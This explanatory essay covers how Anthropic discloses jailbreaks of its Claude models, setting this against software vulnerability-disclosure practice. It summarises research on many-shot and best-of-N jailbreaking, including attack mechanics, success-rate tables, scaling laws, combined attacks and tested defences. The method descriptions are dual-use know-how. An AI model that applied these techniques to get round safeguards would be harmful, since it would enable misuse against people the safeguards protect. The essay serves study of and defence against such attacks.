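# How Anthropic discloses jailbreaks of its own Claude models

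## What a jailbreak is, and how software flaws are normally disclosed

Anthropic, an American company, develops the Claude family of AI models. It builds safeguards into and around the models to keep them from helping people carry out cyberattacks, make biological weapons or do other serious harm. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give output its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic's researchers look for jailbreaks in Claude, and the company has published some of the attacks they found, beginning with many-shot jailbreaking in April 2024. This attack fills a long prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests.

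When a company finds that users can talk its own model past the safeguards, it must decide whom to tell, when, and how much. Other developers may have the same weakness and would want a warning, and customers would want to know how far they can rely on the product. But a full description would also reach people who want to use the attack. Software companies have long faced the same decision about security bugs, and they developed a procedure for it called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* cites that procedure as the precedent for a process by which AI developers would tell one another about significant risks and how to remedy them.

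### The layers a jailbreak has to defeat

Safety training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks prompts or answers and blocks those it rates as harmful. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, learn from synthetic examples generated from written rules. In monitoring, the company analyses past use for patterns of misuse. Anthropic describes all three safeguards for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and concedes that none is a perfect defence alone.

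The layers fail in different ways. A prompt may disguise a request well enough that the model doesn't refuse it, but still trigger a classifier that checks the same exchange. If a prompt gets past both, the attacker gets the answer. Monitoring can't undo that, but it can help the company notice the attack, stop it and study the technique. For that reason, Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company acknowledges that this rule has real downsides for its relationships with customers.

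Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and it calls this over-blocking a safety margin. With the margin in place, an attack that succeeds only slightly may unlock some of these harmless requests but no dangerous ones. The margin also blocks people doing legitimate work, and Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Jailbreaks fall roughly into three groups. Minor ones reach only into the safety margin. Narrow harmful ones unlock one specific behaviour that the developer actually wanted to block. Universal ones use a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, partly because serious harm usually takes several steps. Someone who can get help with only one step still has to manage the rest, but Anthropic notes in its draft scheme for rating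 jailbreaks that a broad technique is more likely to cover them all.

In its June 2026 statement, Anthropic said it suspected that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone would likely find universal jailbreaks eventually. By then, its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and it covers only the period up to the end of that month. If people do keep finding jailbreaks, developers will have to make disclosure decisions repeatedly for as long as they sell models.

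### The procedure for software flaws

CERT/CC is the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of flaws to vendors and publishes advisories. Its *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a process for reducing the adversary's advantage while a flaw is being mitigated. If a flaw becomes public before there is a remedy, attackers can exploit it until one arrives, but users who never learn of the flaw cannot protect themselves or judge how the vendor behaved. CERT/CC describes participants as repeatedly asking what they should do about what they know, and who else needs to know what, and when. The process ends when there is nothing more to do and nobody else who needs to know.

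The finder is the person or organisation that identifies the flaw. The vendor made or maintains the product. An optional coordinator helps them work with each other and with any other vendors. CERT/CC also defines separate roles for the reporter, who notifies the vendor and is usually the finder, and the deployer, who has to install the fix. One organisation can hold several of these roles.

In outline the procedure runs like this:

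1. A finder discovers a flaw and documents it well enough for someone else to reproduce it.
2. The finder tells the vendor in private, or goes to a coordinator if the vendor does not respond.
3. The vendor validates the report and decides how urgent it is beside the other reports in the queue.
4. The vendor, the finder or a coordinator notifies other vendors whose products have the same flaw.
5. The vendors prepare and test a fix, or at least a workaround, and the finder may confirm that it works.
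6. The parties publish an advisory that describes the flaw and the remedy, and deployers install the fix.
7. The advisory credits the finder.

The private report is usually followed by an embargo, an agreed period during which everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it from the public until the advisory is published. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties are involved and more time passes, and that if one person could find the flaw, someone else can too. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is usually a strong reason to publish sooner.

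The advisory comes with a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a catalogue number that everyone can use to refer to the same flaw. It also comes with a CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score, which rates the flaw's severity up to a maximum of 10.0 so that users can decide what to patch first.

### One flaw from report to credit

React is a widely used library for building website interfaces. On 29 November 2025, a security researcher, Lachlan Davidson, reported that an attacker could, without logging in, run their own code on servers that used certain React components. He sent the report through Meta's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. According to the timeline in React's advisory (2025), Meta's security researchers confirmed the flaw the next day and began work on a fix with the React team.

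The React team had a fix by 1 December but did not publish it yet, because several other frameworks, including Next.js and React Router, contained or depended on the vulnerable packages, and many sites ran at hosting companies that could block attacks themselves. The team spent the next two days working with hosting providers and open-source projects to check the fix and put temporary protections in place. On 3 December it released the fix and the advisory together, identifying the vulnerability as CVE-2025-55182 with a CVSS score of 10.0. The team thanked Davidson by name in the advisory and withheld further technical detail until the rollout of the fix was complete.

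The embargo lasted only four days, and no outside coordinator took part. Users had even less time to install the fix. Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, recorded that a working public exploit began to circulate about 30 hours after the advisory, and he released his own demonstrations some hours later. Users who had not updated by then were exposed to an attack that anyone could download. Publication makes users safer only if they can act on it quickly, so the team wanted the hosting companies involved beforehand.

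### The written norms

The international standard for vendors is ISO/IEC 29147, last updated in October 2018. It sets out how vendors should receive reports of possible flaws and publish information about the remedy. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the work between a report's arrival and its disclosure. ISO (2018) addresses ISO/IEC 29147 to vendors "who choose to practice vulnerability disclosure", so following it is voluntary. ISO confirmed ISO/IEC 29147 in 2024 and now lists it for revision.

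The CERT Guide adapts the phases of ISO/IEC 30111 and adds what CERT/CC has learned from handling cases. Much of its advice is about conduct, such as that vendors should presume anyone who took the trouble to report a flaw means well, and that all parties should avoid surprising one another. CERT/CC offers no formula for when to publish, and it calls disclosure a "wicked problem", meaning one whose requirements are incomplete, contradictory and liable to change.

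Google Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software made by Google and other companies, discloses them on a fixed schedule. Under its policy (Google Project Zero, 2019), last updated in July 2025, a vendor has 90 days from the report to make a fix available to users. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix. If not, the team publishes them on day 90, unless the vendor commits to delivering a fix within another 14 days. For a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, the deadline is seven days.

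Project Zero adopted deadlines because its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors decide when to publish, and many fixes took over six months while some flaws were never fixed. A vendor who believes that only he and the finder know of a flaw has no reason to hurry. Project Zero thinks that belief is often false, since attackers regularly find the same bugs. By July 2025 the team had recorded 2,131 reports under the 90-day rule and had published only 95 flaws for which users had no patch. These are the team's own counts, and they don't show how many fixes would have come in time without a deadline, but the slow fixes of the earlier decade suggest that the deadline helped.

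One objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it endangers users. Project Zero replies that it typically discloses only one link in a chain of exploits, so an attacker still has substantial work to do, and that anyone able to do that work could usually have found another way in. This argument is weaker when the attacker has less work left, and with a jailbreak, the attacker may only need to copy the prompt.

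### When several vendors share a flaw

In the React case, a single team owned the faulty code, but often several vendors have made the same mistake independently or built on the same design. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association that also maintains CVSS, addresses such cases in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). FIRST asks vendors to know who their peers are, set up channels to them in advance and bring in a coordinator when many vendors are involved. It says vendors should get a "reasonable embargo period" to investigate and prepare fixes, unless the flaw is already public or under attack. It also points out that a vendor who publishes a fix may reveal the same flaw in other vendors' products.

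Its cautionary example is a weakness in the system that translates website names into network addresses. One program, djbdns, had a protection against it in 1999, but many competing programs lacked one until 2008, when somebody demonstrated a practical attack. The protection had come up on public mailing lists in the meantime, but this general publicity did not get the other vendors to act.

MadeYouReset shows how such a case can go with a coordinator. The flaw, found by researchers at Tel Aviv University, let attackers overload web servers using HTTP/2, a common protocol for web traffic. CERT/CC lists responses from vendors dated from 28 May 2025 onwards. The researchers disclosed the flaw publicly on 13 August, according to *MadeYouReset* by Forster, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), which gives the account of Cloudflare, one of the companies notified in May. Fastly, which delivers web content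 for other sites, had its fix running everywhere by 2 June. Varnish Software gave its enterprise customers a fix in June and released the one for its free version on the day of publication. But the working group responsible for the protocol insisted that the fault lay in particular implementations, and the Node.js team did not consider it a vulnerability at all. Several products received their own CVE identifiers because the flaw showed up differently in each.

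Project Zero is more cautious about sharing reports. By default it tells only whoever is responsible for the fix, because it has seen leaks and slower patches when others shared reports with third parties. Since July 2025 it has been trying a compromise (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it says publicly that a report exists and when the deadline falls, but leaves out the technical details. Companies that build on the affected product then know that a fix is coming and can prepare to pass it on. FIRST and Project Zero disagree about who needs to know early, and both can point to cases that went wrong.

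CERT/CC has already used this process for jailbreaks. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked, with almost identical wording, on several companies' models, including Claude. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the advisory on 25 April and credited the two reporters, David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle. It rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own and was more concerned that they worked across vendors. According to the advisory, various vendors had altered their services, but the only vendor statement in it is from DeepSeek, which called the matter a traditional jailbreak and denied that it was a flaw in the system's architecture. CERT/CC listed Anthropic's status as "Unknown", with no statement received.

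### Anthropic's several roles

In that case Anthropic was a vendor hearing from outsiders, but it also finds flaws in other people's software. According to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), by 2 November 2026 it had used Claude to find and disclose 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities. It follows the usual process for these flaws, reporting them privately to the maintainers, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing them. The policy for this work, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, does not generally cover reports that outsiders make to Anthropic about its own products.

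When Anthropic's researchers find a jailbreak in Claude, the company is often both finder and vendor. FIRST advises a vendor that discovers a flaw in a product already in use to correct it, release the update and publish an advisory. If the vendor catches the flaw before anyone uses the product, it need not coordinate with anybody, with some exceptions. The two that matter for language models are when the flaw may also exist in a similar product and when it may belong to a previously unknown class of weakness. In either case other vendors have reason to want to know, and the company has to decide when to tell them, without a deadline set by an outside finder.

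## Measuring the attacks and testing repairs

Anthropic's researchers documented many-shot jailbreaking and tested repairs for it. A jailbreak is harder to document than most bugs because the same request may fail a hundred times and then succeed, or fail in a short prompt and succeed in a long one. The researchers therefore measured how often the attack worked and how that rate rose as the attacker put in more effort. Anthropic has since replaced every Claude model in these experiments, so the success rates are out of date. The shapes of the curves remain useful because they help distinguish a repair that stops the attack from one that only forces the attacker to use a longer prompt.

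### How the many-shot attack works

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By the time Anthropic announced the attack in its post *Many-shot jailbreaking* on 2 April 2024, some windows held a million tokens or more, the length of several novels.

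The extra room made a known attack much stronger. Other researchers had already studied short versions, which place a few invented dialogues before the attacker's real request. A safety-trained model will probably still refuse when there are only a few. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested the attack with hundreds of dialogues.

The researchers generated the dialogues with a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, and noted that an open-source model of that kind would also work. The plain version of the attack needed access through the API, the interface for programmers, because chat products such as Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

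### Success rates on Claude 2.0 and other models

The main test set contained questions that would break the usage policies of large AI providers. The helpful-only model generated about 10,000 of them, and the researchers checked 200 from each of four categories by hand. Claude 2.0 served as the judge: after seeing about a dozen labelled examples, it sorted answers into refusals and potentially harmful replies, and it matched human labels about 98% of the time in a trial on 2,000 answers. This is how often Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer, in per cent, according to Anil and colleagues:

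| Invented dialogues | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The attack hardly ever worked with eight or fewer dialogues. The researchers extended it to prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens and saw no plateau, although the success rate for discriminatory content rose only about three points between 128 and 205 dialogues. They described the attack as working consistently at 256 dialogues, the most they tested. That description is generous for violent and hateful content, where most attempts still failed at 205 dialogues.

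Some behaviours took fewer dialogues to elicit. Another set consisted of 568 harmless questions, and the attack succeeded if Claude 2.0 insulted the user. Claude did so more than half the time with about eight dialogues, and more than 90% of the time with 256.

To compare developers, the researchers used yes/no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy. They tested Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and found that around 128 dialogues were enough to make all five adopt the harmful behaviour. They left out Google's models, which did not expose the probabilities the study needed. The comparison is good evidence that these developers' models shared the flaw, which is what matters for deciding whom to tell. It is weak evidence about how much harm the attack could do on each model, because answering "yes" to a question about psychopathy is very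 different from explaining how to build a weapon.

A developer who tried to block the attack by filtering for the standard user and assistant labels would miss easy variants. When the researchers swapped the labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", the attack still worked. It apparently worked a little better, perhaps because the altered format was less like the conversations in the model's safety training.

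The attack also requires examples of harmful answers. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon presumably doesn't have good answers about biological weapons to put in the prompt. Anil and colleagues tested whether examples from other subjects would work. For a target question about deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but a mix from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception. In most other categories, mixed examples worked less well than matching ones, but they still became more effective as their number grew. The researchers concluded that a long and varied enough prompt might work as a universal jailbreak, but they did not build one.

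Other members of the team repeated the work with their own code on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Many-shot jailbreaking beat every other technique in the benchmark's comparison on Claude 2.0, sometimes by a wide margin. The team fairly called this an unofficial replication, since its own members did it.

### The power law

Counting successes is a poor way to study an attack that rarely works. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a few hundred tests will probably produce no successes. Anil and colleagues therefore also recorded the probability that a model assigned to a particular harmful answer, which they could measure even when the model would almost never give that answer. They took the negative logarithm of this probability, called the negative log-likelihood, which falls as the attack gets stronger. It is about 9.2 if the probability is 0.01%, about 4.6 if it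 is 1%, and 0 if the model is certain to give the answer.

For a prompt with *n* dialogues, the average over many questions followed this formula:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ dialogues})] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

*C* measures how unlikely the harmful answer is at the start. The exponent *α* measures how quickly extra dialogues reduce that resistance. *K* is a floor that remains however long the prompt becomes. If *K* is zero, the formula gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, where *C* sets the intercept and *α* sets the slope.

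The attack therefore has no length at which it suddenly starts working. Each doubling of the number of dialogues shrinks the first term by the same proportion, even in prompts too short to succeed, so the researchers could use short prompts to forecast how long a successful one would have to be.

In-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without being retrained, follows the same kind of curve. For example, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will usually translate the next word in the list. Much of the usefulness of language models depends on this ability. Anil and colleagues gave the base model underlying Claude 2.0 increasing numbers of examples from six harmless test sets, including trivia and common-sense questions, and its performance also improved along power laws. They took this as evidence that many-shot jailbreaking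 works by the same mechanism, with the model learning from the examples in the prompt to comply with harmful requests.

A simplified mathematical model makes the link more plausible. Suppose one component of the network gathers a summary of each dialogue and passes on the average. As the number of random dialogues, *n*, grows, this average gets closer to its long-run value, and the expected effect on the final answer approaches its limit with an error proportional to 1/*n*, a power law with an exponent of 1. The researchers did not check whether Claude works this way. Their main evidence is that the curves are similar, but different processes can produce similar curves.

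If this explanation is right, the jailbreak is hard to repair because of how the model learns from its prompt, and safety training has little to do with the difficulty. A developer who makes a model ignore patterns in its prompt will stop the jailbreak, but may also stop the model from learning from the user's own examples.

It would also explain why larger models were often more vulnerable. Larger models tend to be better at in-context learning, so they also pick up the harmful pattern faster. Within the Claude 2.0 family, the larger models needed fewer dialogues for the same chance of success, and their *α* was higher. The rule had exceptions, though. On two harmless test sets, an older family of models was fitted well by an alternative formula in which the speed of learning did not depend on size.

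### Repairs that only delayed the attack

Anthropic could have stopped the attack by shortening the context window, but that would have taken away a feature its customers wanted. The researchers looked for less drastic repairs and judged each by its effect on the curve. A useful repair would flatten the slope or raise the floor *K*, because raising the intercept alone would just force the attacker to write a longer prompt.

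Suppose, for example, that *K* is zero, *α* is 0.5, and an attack succeeds once the negative log-likelihood falls to 1. With *C* at 8, the attacker needs 64 dialogues. If the developer doubles *C* to 16, the attacker needs 256. If the developer instead keeps *C* at 8 and halves *α* to 0.25, the attacker needs 4,096, and with *α* at zero no number of dialogues is enough.

Anil and colleagues first measured how ordinary safety training changed the curve. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model on good example answers, and in reinforcement learning they reward good answers and penalise bad ones. Both methods raised the intercept without reducing the slope, so more of the same training would not have solved the problem.

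Next, the researchers trained against the attack itself. They fine-tuned a model on prompts with up to ten dialogues, some harmful and some not, each prompt ending with a harmless answer. They then tested it with up to 30 dialogues. The model was less likely to give a harmful answer when the prompt held few dialogues, but adding more weakened its resistance about as fast as before. Reinforcement learning with many-shot prompts on a smaller Claude 2.0 model had the same result.

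Delaying the attack may be enough for a developer, because the required number of dialogues grows exponentially with the intercept. The researchers allowed that this might protect a model with a limited context window, but noted that an attacker can lower the intercept again by combining the many-shot prompt with another jailbreak. When they did this with a published technique that pushes the model to begin its reply with agreement, harmful answers became more likely at every prompt length. Larger context windows also help the attacker. A window of a million tokens holds about 14 times as much as the longest prompts in the study, which would offset an almost fourfold increase in *C* under the assumptions of the invented example.

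Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better. In one version, the researchers put 20 examples of refusals in front of the incoming prompt. With 205 dialogues in the attack, this lowered the success rate only from 61% to 54%. A defender could add more refusals as attacks get longer, but the researchers thought this impractical. In the other version, they added text before and after the prompt to warn Claude 2.0 that it might be facing a trick, which lowered the success rate from 61% to 2%.

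Those warnings, a few sentences of plain English, produced the best result in the study. But the researchers did not measure whether the warnings made Claude less useful for ordinary requests, leaving that for future work. They also tested the warnings against standard many-shot prompts but not against attackers who knew of the warnings and adapted. When Anthropic published the study, it said it had put some mitigations in place, without specifying which, and was still studying prompt-based methods and their trade-offs.

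### A repair that flattened the slope

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result with fine-tuning. Nina Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 study. The pair combined two defences and tested them on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with a window of 8,192 tokens.

One defence was to clean up the input by removing the special markers that chat models use to separate the user's text from the assistant's. A company that hosts a model can strip these markers from anything a user submits, so the attacker has to invent substitutes. The other defence was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples, a mixture of many-shot attacks that end in a proper refusal or a polite answer, normal conversations, and number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples in the prompt. Half of the attacks used invented markers, to prepare the model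 for attackers who get around the clean-up.

Cleaning the input alone flattened the slope, and fine-tuning flattened it further, often to zero. With 48 dialogues, the untuned model was highly vulnerable, but the attack almost never succeeded against the fine-tuned model, according to two AI judges. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests than the untuned model, which is unusual because safety training often increases such refusals.

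These findings seem to contradict the 2024 study, which found that fine-tuning did not change the slope. Prompt length may explain the difference. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten dialogues and tested on as many as 30, so they were testing whether resistance would carry over to attacks longer than those in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 dialogues for harmful questions and up to 65 for insults, and their tests stopped at 48. They showed that training works within the range it covers, but an attacker can go beyond that range if the model's context window is large enough. On one of their four test sets the slope did not vanish, and they projected that the attack would begin to work again at about 256 dialogues. That would take roughly 32,000 tokens, which is four times their model's context window but a small part of a million-token one.

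### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024) described an attack that needs a great many short prompts, rather than the one very long prompt used in many-shot jailbreaking. Three of the authors worked at Anthropic, which also provided funding and computing credits.

The attacker's program makes small random changes to a harmful request, such as altering capital letters or scrambling characters, while keeping it readable. It sends the altered request to the model and checks the answer. If the model refuses, the program makes a new set of random changes and tries again, until the model gives a harmful answer or the program has made *N* attempts. The program needs no access to the model's inner workings, and no attempt depends on the results of earlier ones.

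The researchers tried up to 10,000 variations of each of 159 HarmBench requests. An AI grader flagged answers that looked harmful, and the researchers reviewed those by hand. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any one answer contained relevant information, even if it was incomplete. The attack success rate is therefore the share of requests for which the attack succeeded at least once, and it can be high even if the model refused thousands of times.

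The attack succeeded on 78% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% of those to GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most resistant of the eight models, at 50%. When the researchers sent each request once, unaltered, the rates were 0.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and zero for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With only 100 variations, the attack still succeeded on 41% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% of those to GPT-4o, where it cost the researchers $9.

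The attack also worked with images and audio. The researchers drew the requests as text in images, with random fonts and colours. With up to 7,200 variations of each, the attack succeeded on 33% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 88% to the older Claude 3 Opus. For spoken requests, they varied features such as speed, pitch and background noise, and succeeded on 59% to 87% of requests across the four audio models they tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not among these because it did not accept audio.

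None of the random changes appears to have special power. The researchers found no significant link between the kind of change and the content of the request, and the models could not distinguish successful prompts from failed ones. The changes worked by making the answers more varied. Language models generate words partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature, so sending the same request repeatedly gives slightly different answers. Random changes to the prompt add much more variation. With 500 attempts, the altered text prompts succeeded on between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as plain repetition, depending on the model. The attack still worked at temperature zero, where the output is nearly fixed.

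Successful prompts were also unreliable, producing a harmful answer only 46% of the time when the researchers sent them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet again at the normal temperature. The usual way of reporting flaws, in which a finder sends the vendor one successful prompt, works badly here. The prompt may well fail when the vendor tries it, and if the vendor blocks it, the attacker's program will find another. The flaw is the model's sensitivity to trivial changes, and a finder can only demonstrate that by running many attempts and reporting the success rate.

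### How success grows with the number of attempts

Hughes and colleagues found a power law here too:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a\,N^{-b}$$

ASR is the attack success rate after *N* attempts, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. As *N* grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the success rate climbs towards 100%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a curve through the published figures of 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000 has a *b* of about 0.28. It gives 75% at 6,000 attempts, where the researchers reported 74%. The success rate keeps rising slowly with more attempts, and the attacker needs only computing power to make them.

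A developer can use the law to estimate how often an attacker with more resources might succeed. The researchers fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. But the forecasts were consistently too low for models that turned out to be easy to break.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, offers an explanation for forecasts that err in this direction. Suppose each attempt on a particular request succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or roughly e^(−*Np*) when *p* is small. Attacks succeed early on the easy requests, so later progress depends on how many requests have a *p* very close to zero. A power law with a fixed exponent requires a fairly thick tail of these hard requests. Biroli argues that the tail is thinner, so the exponent rises as the attack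 continues, and the attack succeeds on the last requests sooner than the power law predicts.

His model borrows from the physics of particles trapped behind barriers. Each request has its own baseline resistance *r*, and each random variation adds an obstacle of random height *h*. At temperature *T*, a single answer is harmful with a probability of

$$p = e^{-(r + h/T)}$$

A higher temperature makes the obstacle easier to cross. Five numbers describe how resistance and obstacles vary across requests. Biroli fitted them on at most 100 variations per request and could then predict success rates at 10,000 variations.

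If he is right, a developer who runs a modest test and extends the power law will underestimate a determined attacker. But he tested five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. In most experiments he added random noise directly to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a customer of Claude cannot do, though he found the same structure when he scrambled characters, as the original attack does. His results don't give a success rate for any current commercial model.

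### Combining the two attacks

Hughes and colleagues also put a many-shot prompt with 100 dialogues in front of each request, then randomly varied the combined prompt. With this method, breaking 74% of the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 274 attempts instead of 6,000. The researchers called this a 28-fold improvement, but 6,000 divided by 274 is about 22.

The many-shot prompt alone drew harmful answers to only 6.3% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Claude 2.0, 128 dialogues had drawn them to between 29% and 64% of questions, depending on the category. The two studies used different questions and judges, so the gap doesn't measure progress exactly, but it is large enough to suggest that the newer model resisted the plain attack much better. That should give developers little comfort, because the many-shot prompt still saved the attacker thousands of attempts when used in the combined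 attack. This supports the earlier worry that attackers would combine techniques to undo a repair.

### Defences against repeated attempts

The researchers tested best-of-N on models with stronger defences than ordinary safety training. One such defence, circuit breaking, interferes with a model's internal processing when it starts to move towards harmful output. It helped but still performed poorly as a safeguard. Best-of-N succeeded on 52% of the requests against a Llama 3 model with circuit breaking, compared with 94% against a Llama model of the same size without it.

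Under the post announcing *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether any defence changed the slope of the curve. A reply, apparently from one of the authors, said that circuit breaking did, a bit, unlike the fine-tuning in the 2024 many-shot study. Another reply said that the attack's success rate after 3,000 attempts was 69.2% on o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and closer to 90% on the comparable GPT-4o-mini. The later version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, added reasoning models such as o1 to the list of defences that the attack could get around.

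The same reply about circuit breaking contained a prediction that classifiers on prompts and answers would change the slope significantly. There is good reason to expect this, because although random changes to a prompt may get the model to comply, the attacker needs a readable answer, and a separate classifier can judge that answer without seeing the scrambled request. The researchers had not tested this when they published, but Anthropic later took that approach with its Constitutional Classifiers.

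## Warning other developers before publishing

Many-shot jailbreaking worked on models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral as well as on Claude, so Anthropic had reason to warn competitors before publishing the attack. In a 2023 statement to the UK government, Anthropic had called for a "responsible disclosure process" between developers, modelled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A developer that found a significant risk would share the evidence and any mitigation, so that others could test and protect their own models. Anthropic hoped this would make future models safer and reduce misuse of deployed ones.

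Anthropic noted that the White House commitments, voluntary promises on AI safety that it and other companies made to the US government in July 2023, had highlighted the importance of a process for warning other developers. Anthropic was already piloting the process with other AI laboratories, which it did not name. It did not propose a waiting period before publication, a coordinator, or a way to deal with a developer who ignores a warning. It acknowledged that best practices were still unclear, and committed to experimenting and sharing what it learned with governments and other laboratories.

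### The warning about many-shot jailbreaking

When Anil and colleagues announced the attack on 2 April 2024, they wrote that they had already briefed other AI developers. They had also shared the details in confidence with many researchers at universities and competing companies. They gave the fullest account of the briefing later that year, in the NeurIPS version of their paper. After discovering how well the attack worked, they wrote, they held a "responsible disclosure meeting" with many providers of language models and presented their findings, including those on mitigations. The competitors therefore probably heard about the warning text that had worked best against the attack, and could have tried it on their own models.

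Anthropic did not say which companies attended. The researchers mentioned "many" providers in one place and "some of the largest" in another. OpenAI, Meta and Mistral had an obvious reason to attend, since the attack had worked on their models. So did Google, which offered some of the longest context windows.

Anthropic also left out the date of the meeting and the length of the notice. In a checklist for the conference, the researchers stated that they had warned providers before submitting the paper, to give them time to prepare. In the paper's references, they noted that they had consulted OpenAI's list of models on 28 January 2024, so the project was under way at least nine weeks before the announcement. The competitors may have had a month or two of notice if the meeting followed the discovery promptly, but they may also have had only a few days.

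The difference matters because some repairs take much longer than others. A developer could add a warning to incoming prompts fairly quickly, but would need more time to retrain a model and check that it still worked well. Without the dates, nobody outside the meeting can judge whether the notice was long enough for either repair.

The researchers did not report whether any of the developers they had briefed replied or installed a fix. ITPro's *A new LLM jailbreaking technique could let users exploit AI models* repeated that the researchers had informed competitors, but quoted no competitor. Customers of the other companies learned that their provider might have the flaw, but not whether it had done anything about it.

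Advance notice could do little for two of the affected models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, because people can download open models like these and run them on their own machines. Their developers could use the warning to improve the next release but could not fix copies that users already had. This mattered less for Llama 2, because its context window of 4,096 tokens left little room for the attack.

The researchers did not release their code or data, saying both were proprietary. This probably did little to hinder attackers, since the method was simple and the paper described it in detail. The researchers also claimed on the checklist to have provided an effective mitigation. This claim was too strong, because they had not yet measured whether the warning text made Claude less useful.

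### Anthropic's reasons for publishing

Anil and colleagues gave four reasons for making the attack public:

- Publication would help developers repair the flaw sooner.
- They had already told other developers and researchers about it.
- Somebody else would probably discover it soon.
- Current models did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks.

Only the last of these depends directly on how capable the models are, but greater capability changes how much weight the others can bear.

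Anthropic had found the flaw hard to fix and hoped that more researchers would help fix it faster. A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery published a repair that worked well on a small open model at moderate prompt lengths. Panickssery had worked on the original study and already knew of the attack, which weakens the case that the announcement led to the repair. Researchers were still finding the weakness in 2025, when *An Empirical Study of Long-Context Vulnerabilities in LLMs* tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that context length was the main factor in the attack's success. Even repeated examples or random filler text could get past a model's safeguards, so an attacker may not need hundreds of carefully written harmful dialogues.

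Publication also helped people improve the attack. Hughes and colleagues used many-shot prompts to speed up their best-of-N attack. They did this to measure the risk, but an attacker could read the same papers. With a more capable model, each week without a fix would do more harm. The case for publication then depends on whether people outside the private briefings can contribute something that those inside cannot. For a closed model protected by classifiers that outsiders cannot inspect, their contribution may be small.

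Anthropic had already warned competitors, which removed an objection to publishing but did not give it a reason to publish. It also said it wanted to foster a culture in which developers and researchers share such exploits openly with each other. They could do much of that in private, but a public account also reaches developers Anthropic had overlooked and companies that build products on someone else's model.

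For a more capable model, a developer disclosing a jailbreak would want better evidence that its warning had worked. Holding a meeting would not be enough if the recipients still had no defence. Anthropic would need to know whether they had reproduced the attack and how long they needed to respond, and it would have to decide what to do if one of them could not fix the flaw at all.

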